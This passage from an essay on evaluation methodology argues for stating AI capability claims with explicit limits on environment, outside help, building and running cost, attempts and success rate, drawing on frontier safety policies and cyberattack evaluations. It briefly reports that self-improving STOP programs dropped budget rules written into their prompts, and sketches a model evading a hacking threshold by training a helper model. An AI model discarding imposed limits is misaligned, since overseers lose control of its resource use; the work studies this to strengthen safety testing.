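Larger projects show what agents can build with a bigger budget, but it's harder to tell how much of the result came from the model. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, wrote a compiler for the C programming language. A compiler translates a program into instructions a processor can carry out. The agents had no internet access and needed about two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of model use. Their compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code, for three kinds of processor.

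The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini designed the harness and the tests, and improved them when the agents got stuck. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, a widely used compiler that people have developed since the 1980s. The harness compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to be in the files compiled by Claude's compiler, so each agent could look for a different bug.

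The $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's time, and it covers only one successful project, which isn't enough to estimate a success rate. An evaluator repeating the build as a test would have to define the task carefully, because a plain interpreter with access to GCC could "compile Linux" by passing every file to GCC. Claude's compiler passed one small part to GCC, the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs. The task should therefore be to write a compiler that works by itself, with GCC available only for checking.

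OpenAI's protein-design work of November 2026 raises the same problem, but here the help came from trained models. OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five intended targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so GPT-6.2 did not achieve this result alone. An evaluator could find out what GPT-6.2 added by running the same biology models with a simple script in its place.

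About 11% of the designs bound to their targets. If each design independently had an 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that did.

### Buying skill

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on a task need not reflect intelligence, because developers can produce skill with unlimited data or built-in knowledge. A chess engine can play well because its programmers understood chess. With enough examples, a system that only looks up the most similar past case can also perform well, even if it can't handle anything new. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. He designed the ARC puzzles to need only basic knowledge that nearly all people share, such as counting and recognising objects.

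TrainExplorer's library of selected papers is built-in knowledge of this kind.

ARC Prize later found that using more computing during a test can also improve performance, and it limited how much could be spent on it. Its public leaderboard allowed up to $10,000 per run. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within that limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In the 2025 competition, each entry could run for up to 12 hours, without internet access, on about $50 worth of computing.

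These limits cover running cost but not what entrants spend beforehand. A team can generate a huge number of practice puzzles, train a model on them for weeks and submit the finished model, so it can still buy skill as Chollet described. This gap is serious for a measure of learning efficiency but matters less for a safety claim, which counts only what M uses after it gets the task.

### From a share of training cost to a realistic attacker

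Company safety policies describe capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, and must also specify how hard an evaluator should try to find those capabilities.

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, a model reached the third safety level if it had certain dangerous capabilities either immediately or after improvements costing less than 1% of its total training cost. These improvements included fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and scaffolding (another word for the harness).

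This limit was clear, and most of the 16 improvements in the review cited by the *International AI Safety Report* would have fallen within it. But it depended on the developer's spending rather than the attacker's. For a model that cost $100 million to train, it allowed $1 million of improvements. If a more efficient method later produced an equally capable model for $5 million, the limit for that model would be only $50,000, even though attackers would have as much money as before. It also set no limit on the cost of running whatever the improved model built.

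In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the percentage with a comparison to realistic attackers. Its evaluators had to show that, with enough resources to judge what such attackers could do, they still couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model. They also had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU have used similar standards:

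| Document | How hard evaluators should try | Where it puts AI research ability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (from October 2024) | As hard as a realistic attacker could, including fine-tuning and scaffolding | Separate threshold |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Enough to approximate what the attacker in question could get out of the model | Separate category, "AI self-improvement" |
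| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | With scaffolding, to cover systems that people are likely to build with the model | Separate domain, machine learning research |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | At least as well as realistic misusers could | Within the risk of losing control of AI |

The attacker is a better basis for the limit than the training cost, but none of these documents specifies how much money the attacker has, how many attempts the attacker can make or how often those attempts need to succeed. Two evaluators following the same policy could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one imagined a student with $500 and the other a criminal group with $5 million. The EU code requires enough computing power for long and repeated test runs but gives no amount.

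The thresholds for AI research contain more figures. One Google DeepMind threshold describes a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost as the team. OpenAI's highest threshold includes a model that makes an advance like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's policy at first set the threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3, from February 2026, sets it at a much larger effect, such as fitting two years of earlier AI progress into one.

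These figures concern costs and speeds at a leading AI company. They don't set a limit for someone who uses the model to build one harmful program.

### Whether a separate threshold is enough

A separate threshold for building ability lets a developer address it once instead of separately for every danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, for example, lists machine learning research alongside cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It defines each threshold as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in one of the main foreseeable ways.

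In the other categories, the policies do count some systems that a model builds. For example, the companies' tests for cyberattacks include writing a program that breaks into a server. Evaluators also supply scaffolding that makes a model more capable. The policies are less clear about whether a model gets credit in the cybersecurity category if it first trains a second model that finds the security hole. The EU code comes closest to addressing this. It mentions AI that creates or improves other AI systems by itself, but it does so under loss of control.

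This leaves a gap because training a model for one narrow task is much easier than automating AI research. Rank and colleagues' best agent in March 2026 was far behind the developers' versions overall. Yet GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which scored only about 20% overall, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own instruction-following version scored 67%. The agent had ten hours and a chip that cost at most $30 to rent. Google had trained its version for many uses, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent was better at training models in general, but an attacker who needs a model for a single purpose doesn't need an agent with that general ability.

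Suppose M can't find the hole in the hospital's server directly, but can train a small model that is unusually good at finding that kind of hole. M may be far from able to replace a team of AI researchers, so it stays below the separate threshold for AI research. It also fails to find the hole in the cybersecurity test if the evaluators give it scaffolding but no time or hardware for training. Both results are correct, but the evaluators still miss the danger. The separate threshold helps even less if M writes an ordinary program, as it does with a chess engine, because that isn't AI research.

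Evaluators could instead let M build programs and models during the test for each danger, using up to a plausible attacker's budget. The main drawback is cost, which is modest for small builds. The chips for all 28 combinations in PostTrainBench cost up to about $840. But repeating a $20,000 build often enough to estimate a success rate would be expensive, and evaluators would have to do it for every danger.

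Tests of this kind would also miss what a developer could do with a model given many months and thousands of chips. If each model helps train a better one, later models may be dangerous in ways that testing the first within an attacker's budget would not reveal. OpenAI's threshold for progress sustained over several months suits that case better. A developer needs to test what outsiders could build in each area of danger and to set a separate threshold for what the company itself could build.

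Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, give another reason not to rely on one measurement of a model. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* distinguishes three kinds of improvement that don't come from a better base model. Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs, systems gain from scaffolding, tools or narrow fine-tuning, and asset gain from restricted resources such as classified data or specialised equipment. For instance, one method of combining many answers brought a 4-billion-parameter model level with OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini.

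They suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the absolute limit of its capability. This is the right form for a capability claim, but they don't propose specific amounts of money or time. They also doubt that developers can anticipate everything outsiders will try. Asset gain is especially hard to test because evaluators usually lack the restricted data or equipment, though few attackers have them either.

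Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still determines what scaffolding can achieve. Google's Big Sleep, the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software, relied on a leading model. They agree that base models still matter, but reply that as cheaper and more widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous capabilities even if the best systems stay ahead. GLM-4.7's results on PostTrainBench partly support both sides. A better harness more than quadrupled its score, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than that with an ordinary harness.

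Once someone publishes a good harness, anyone can copy it, so a model that passed its tests in March may fail the same tests in November, even if the model hasn't changed. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend testing models again after release when new methods appear. A claim that a model can't do something within an attacker's budget also needs a date, because the same money buys better help each year.

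## Writing a limited definition and checking that it separates models

Existing tests and safety policies set some of the necessary limits and leave others open. A definition with all of them in place goes like this: M can do X if, in a stated environment and with at most a stated amount of outside help, building cost, running cost and number of attempts, M gets X done at or above a stated success rate. As a formula,

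A model M can do a task X if and only if, using M, X gets done in environment E with probability at least s under fixed resource limits. The resources in h must all belong to the permitted set H, and the amounts b, r and k must not exceed B, R and K.

Small letters stand for what M uses in one complete try, and the matching capitals for the limits. The example values, for the hospital's server, are invented:

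| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | The task, with a rule for what counts as success | Take control of the server |
| E | The environment: the target, the computer that runs the finished program, and the date | One version of the server software, one ordinary laptop, December 2026 |
| h, H | The outside help M gets, and the list of help the claim allows | Public manuals, software that runs Python, yes-or-no results from a private copy of the server |
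| b, B | The building cost and its limit | $5,000 |
| r, R | The running cost of each run and its limit | $10 and one hour |
| k, K | The number of attempts and its limit | 1,000 on the private copy, 20 on the real server |
| s | The required success rate | 1% |

Here h ⊆ H means that everything M gets is on the list, and Pr is the long-run share of complete tries that would succeed. As before, b includes failed versions and any search for a good prompt. A claim about n uses also needs a limit on b + n·r.

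An evaluator can also use the formula to measure only direct capability by setting B to zero, in which case r includes only the resources used to run M itself.

An inability claim states that Pr is below s. Because evaluators can't try every set-up, it needs a safety margin.

Raising a limit should never change the answer from "can" to "can't". *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026), an economics paper, limits the memory and operations of trading programs in a similar way, and notes that a trader with a larger budget can run any program that a smaller budget allows. It tracks the cost of training separately, whereas a constructive definition has to limit that too. Real models don't always use a larger budget well. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that on a test of medical advice, models often reached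 a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The rule still holds if M may stop early and keep what it has produced.

### An early formal version

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote down limits of this kind for a system that builds programs. In STOP, a short program called an improver asks a language model for better versions of some other program and keeps the best. The improver then does the same with its own code.

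The paper's appendix assumes that the model reads and writes at most c tokens per call, and that every program stops after at most b_run steps. If a call takes t steps, a program can make at most b_run/t calls. With a limit of a million steps, for example, a program could make at most 1,000 calls of 1,000 steps each. Each result gets a score from 0 to 1, and a program that crashes or runs out of time gets 0.

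The limit c applies only to a single response. Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver can build a program longer than c by calling the model several times, so limiting response length doesn't limit the size of what a model builds.

Building takes many more resources when the product is itself a builder, because testing an improver means running it through a whole improvement job. If each improver may score 20 programs and call the model 10 times, testing five candidates takes up to (20 + 10) × 5 = 150 scoring and model calls.

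The appendix also gives a non-circular definition of being good at building builders. A coin that lands heads with probability λ determines what each builder does. On heads, the builder works on an ordinary task. On tails, it builds a new builder, and the coin is flipped again for that one. The process uses 1/λ builders on average, or four if λ is 1/4, but the number has no upper limit. With λ = 1/4, about one process in 300 uses more than 20 builders. A capability claim therefore needs a cap on the total resources the chain can use.

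STOP differs from the definition above mainly in that it sets no required success rate. It reports average scores, which are hard to interpret without a comparison. In its main experiment, programs had to predict labels of 0 or 1, so blind guessing gets half right. A simple method that repeatedly asked GPT-4 for improvements averaged 64.2%, only 14 points better than guessing.

The limited set-up separated the models. Over several rounds of self-improvement, average scores rose with GPT-4 and fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Under an unlimited definition, all three would be classified the same way.

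### Removing one limit at a time

Each limit excludes a trivial success that the other limits let through. In each row, every other limit stays at an ordinary value:

| Limit removed | Trivial success that returns |
|---|---|
| Environment | Shannon's perfect player finishes its search before the clock runs out, because nobody said how fast the computer may be |
| Outside help | Someone gives M a finished chess engine, and M passes on its moves |
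| Building cost | M runs Shannon's search on one position for 10^98 years, then hands in a one-line program that prints the move |
| Running cost | M writes Shannon's search in a few minutes, and the search takes 10^98 years to choose a move |
| Attempts | A blind guesser answers every AIME question within 1,000 attempts, for almost no money |
| Success rate | A student types 215 random bytes, which have a 1 in 10^518 chance of crashing the web server |

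The limits partly overlap. For example, a building budget already restricts attempts that cost money, but it does not limit guesses that are nearly free.

Researchers who study machine abilities arrived at part of this list earlier. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, observe that "potential ability" usually refers to the speed and likelihood of attaining an ability, which correspond to build time and success rate. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, asks whether a universal Turing machine could acquire any ability if we ignore its speed and educate it properly. The question sets no limits on time or outside help, so its answer is uninformative.

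### The separation check

A definition can include every limit and still be useless if the numbers are badly chosen. An evaluator can check the numbers by applying the definition to a random generator, a weak coding model and a strong one, raising the budget step by step, and recording the budget at which each verdict changes. The two coding models should be models that clearly differ on other evidence, such as two released several years apart.

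Take the chess match again. The coders have to score more than half the points against a club player rated 1,800. They get the rules of chess, software that runs Python, and up to 1,000 practice matches against an opponent on another computer. The finished engine runs on a laptop with 30 seconds per move, and each complete try allows one engine in the real match. The required success rate is 80%. All the percentages are invented, and stand for 50 complete tries each:

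| Building budget | Random generator | Weak coder | Strong coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (own moves only) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| $10 | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| $100 | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| No limits of any kind | Can | Can | Can |

The strong coder begins to pass at a budget somewhere between $1 and $10, and the weak coder at one between $100 and $1,000, so any budget from $10 to $100 separates them. Both coders fail if they aren't allowed to build anything. With no limits, both coders and the generator pass, because the coders write Shannon's player and the generator eventually prints it for a checker to pick out.

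Calculation alone shows that the generator is far from passing. Even if 10^1000 of the 10^2000 possible 1,000-character programs played well enough, it would need about 10^1000 tries to find one.

The weak coder succeeded in 84% of its fifty tries at $1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%, so its true rate may be below 80%. The evaluator should run more tries at $1,000 but doesn't need more at $1, where the weak coder always failed. *Optimal stopping* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a free tool that runs more tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

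Another way to save money is to get the whole curve from one set of runs. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, and worked out the score at every smaller budget. In the chess example, the evaluator could save the current engine when spending reached $1, $10, $100 and $1,000, and test the saved engines later. This costs at most $50,000 per model, plus the test matches. This method may understate what a model can do with little money, since a model told it has only $10 might work differently than it would in the first $10 of a longer project.

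The evaluator should then keep the building budget fixed and raise another limit, such as the time per move. Shannon put the number of possibilities for a move by each side at 1,000, so an engine that searches two moves ahead for each side in 30 seconds needs about eight hours to search three ahead. If the definition allows eight hours per move, even a crude engine gets stronger, and the weak coder may pass at a lower building budget.

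If both coders get the same verdict at every budget, the definition may be at fault, or the coders may be equally good at chess programming. The evaluator should repeat the check with other tasks before changing the limits.

Tests at fixed budgets separate real models. AISI measured how far models got through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens raised results by up to 59%, far less than the nearly sixfold difference between the models.

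### Taking the budget from the decision

The check shows where a definition separates models, but it shouldn't determine the budget. If a plausible attacker has $1,000, both chess coders in the example can do the task within that budget, and an evaluator who lowers it to $50 to get a neater result hides a danger.

The budget should come from the decision that depends on the claim. A developer deciding whether to let anyone download a model has to consider everyone who might download it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use weapons of mass destruction. An evaluator has to turn this description into numbers: how much money these people have, how long they can work, what equipment and advice they can get, and how many times they can fail before someone notices.

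A budget that suits one purpose may not suit another. In one series of tests, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results would be comparable over time, and acknowledged that this understates what the models can do. The results are useful for tracking progress, but they can't show that a model is unable to do a task.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours and that no model completed with less than 30 million tokens. A definition with a limit of 10 million tokens would have classed the weakest and strongest models alike as unable to complete it. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, models solved around 8% only when they had at least 10 million tokens. Tasks that take humans longer need more compute, so a fixed budget rules out the longest tasks first.

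Too large a budget has the opposite effect. On tasks with few possible answers, even the random generator may pass for a few cents. On harder tasks, weaker models start to pass long before blind search does. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute to match the other model's performance. A budget 25 times larger could therefore remove the difference between the two. However, MIRI also found that extra inference compute eventually stops helping and that models with more training score higher at any budget, so a weaker model may never catch up on some tasks.

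An evaluator can sometimes estimate beforehand whether a budget is anywhere near enough. *The Agent Capability Problem* (2025) proposes the formula

estimated cost = (I_total / I_s) × C_s,

where I_total is the information needed to find the solution, I_s the information gained per action, and C_s the cost of an action. Finding one right setting among about a million takes 20 bits. If each experiment gives half a bit and costs $100, the estimate is 40 × $100 = $4,000. The paper proves that this is a lower bound on the average cost. It isn't a lower bound on the cost of a lucky success: someone who can afford 10,000 guesses has about a 1% chance of hitting the one right setting, which would be enough for the hospital claim, where s is 1%.

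Prices make such claims easier to use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived them from security fixes that hadn't reached users yet. The fixes are outside help, but real attackers can get them too, so they belong on the list H. Someone protecting Firefox users learns much more from this result than from being told that GLM 5.3 "has hacking capabilities".

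### Why a verdict needs a date and a margin

Suppose M reaches the required success rate only when the building budget is $50,000, and the plausible attacker has $5,000. The margin m is then 10. If the cost of the same result falls by a factor g every year, the margin lasts for

log m / log g

years. With g = 4 this is about 20 months, and with g = 10 it is one year.

These rates are assumptions, and costs may not fall smoothly. A better harness can remove the whole margin as soon as someone publishes it, as GLM-4.7's fourfold gain on PostTrainBench suggests. Bogaart and colleagues add that chips can improve much more at running models than in raw speed, so an evaluator who tracks only raw speed will overestimate how long margins last. Dating the claim lets later readers check what has become cheaper since. Testing may also become less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving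 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The margin also has to cover set-ups that the evaluators didn't try. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because they used one simple harness for everything. An attacker who spends weeks adapting a harness to one task may do better with the same money.

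To know that the margin is 10, evaluators have to test with ten times the attacker's budget. If they stop at $5,000, they know only that M failed at that budget, and it might still succeed at $6,000. Establishing a good margin can therefore be very expensive. AISI is trying to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs, but still lists whether this works as an open question.

*InfoAgent* (2026), a paper about software that makes infographics, reports its costs and the prices used to calculate them. Evaluators who also record tokens and chip-hours can update the cost in a claim when prices change, without repeating the test.

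### Why the cut-off needn't be arbitrary

A critic may say that any cut-off is arbitrary, because nothing about $5,000 justifies counting a model as unable at that budget and able at $5,100.

The critic is right about the exact number, but a curve of success against budget shows how much it matters. In the chess example, moving the limit from $20 to $60 would probably change neither verdict, since the strong coder already passes at $10 and the weak coder still fails at $100. Moving it from $2 to $6 could change the strong coder's verdict. An evaluator can report where the limit matters, and a reader who thinks the attacker has $500 can look up the result for that budget instead of arguing about the definition.

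The curve also separates models that get the same verdict. At $1, both coders fall short of the 80% threshold, but one succeeds in 44% of its tries and the other in none. A developer would want to know this, because the first coder could pass 80% if prices fell modestly.

McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of the curve matter. The expensive end is relevant to well-funded attackers, and the cheap end shows how many other people could do the same thing.

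A curve that is still rising where testing stops gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope over the last doubling of the budget,

g_cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the success rate in percent and cap is the largest budget tested. The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase. If the weak coder had succeeded in 74% of its tries at $500, its slope at $1,000 would be 10/0.301, or about 33. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 as weak growth. On the hacking tasks, all ten models they considered were still above that at 50 million tokens.

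A flat curve also needs an explanation. On the 32-step network attack, the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off, probably because the oldest was too weak to get further and the newest had already completed most of the steps. A time limit on each run can also flatten the curve of a model that would have kept improving with more time.

It is unclear how common real plateaus are. MIRI found one in every period it examined, while AISI found none between 10 and 100 million tokens on its simulated attacks. In another set of hacking tests, AISI found that each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, but warned that its samples were too small to estimate the true rates precisely. If each doubling adds 5 points, going from 20% to 50% takes six doublings, or 64 times as many tokens.

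A curve of scores against one budget still depends on all the other limits, so two curves are comparable only if the models had the same help and the same rules for attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. When a success in any of the ten counted, the average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on the mathematics test FrontierMath. Letting models submit new answers added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when they learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't.

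Even with the curve, a developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and someone has to choose the budget on which that decision depends. But that choice then rests on a claim about attackers, which others can dispute with evidence.

### How a reviewer can spot a faulty definition

The quickest way for the reviewer to find missing limits is to check that E, H, B, R, K and s each have a numerical value. Phrases such as "in principle", "given suitable prompting" or "with enough computing" usually mean a limit is missing, as does a running time given only as a growth rate.

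A strict limit on one resource has little effect if M can get the same result by using more of another. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this measure doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss alone while its models became more capable. A capability claim has the same problem if it limits chip-hours but not how long the model can think.

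If every model that can write code passes, the limits may be too loose or the help given to the models may contain the answer. The reviewer should then check how the random generator and a plain interpreter did. If every model fails, the budget may be too small.

The reviewer should also ask why the failed runs ended. In one experiment in *The Organization of Inference* (2026), 46.2% of the runs that included a planning stage hit a 12,000-token limit, but only 0.8% hit a 24,000-token limit. Failures at the lower limit would be weak evidence about the model. McFadyen and colleagues' runs on FrontierMath are better evidence, since over 90% of the ones without feedback ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, and only 5.8% ran out of tokens.

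A limit stated only in the model's instructions may not hold. When Zelikman and colleagues put budget rules in the improver's prompt, later versions of the improver dropped them. The harness should count the resources used and stop the run at the limit.

If success rates fall as the budget rises, the harness may be forcing the model to keep working after it has a good answer.

Finally, a reviewer should check when the evaluators chose the budget. *InfoAgent* used four spending limits, from $0.10 to $0.25 per request, and fixed them before the analysis. If a safety case has a single limit just below the point where the model starts to succeed, and no record that the evaluators chose it beforehand, the reviewer should ask for results at other limits.
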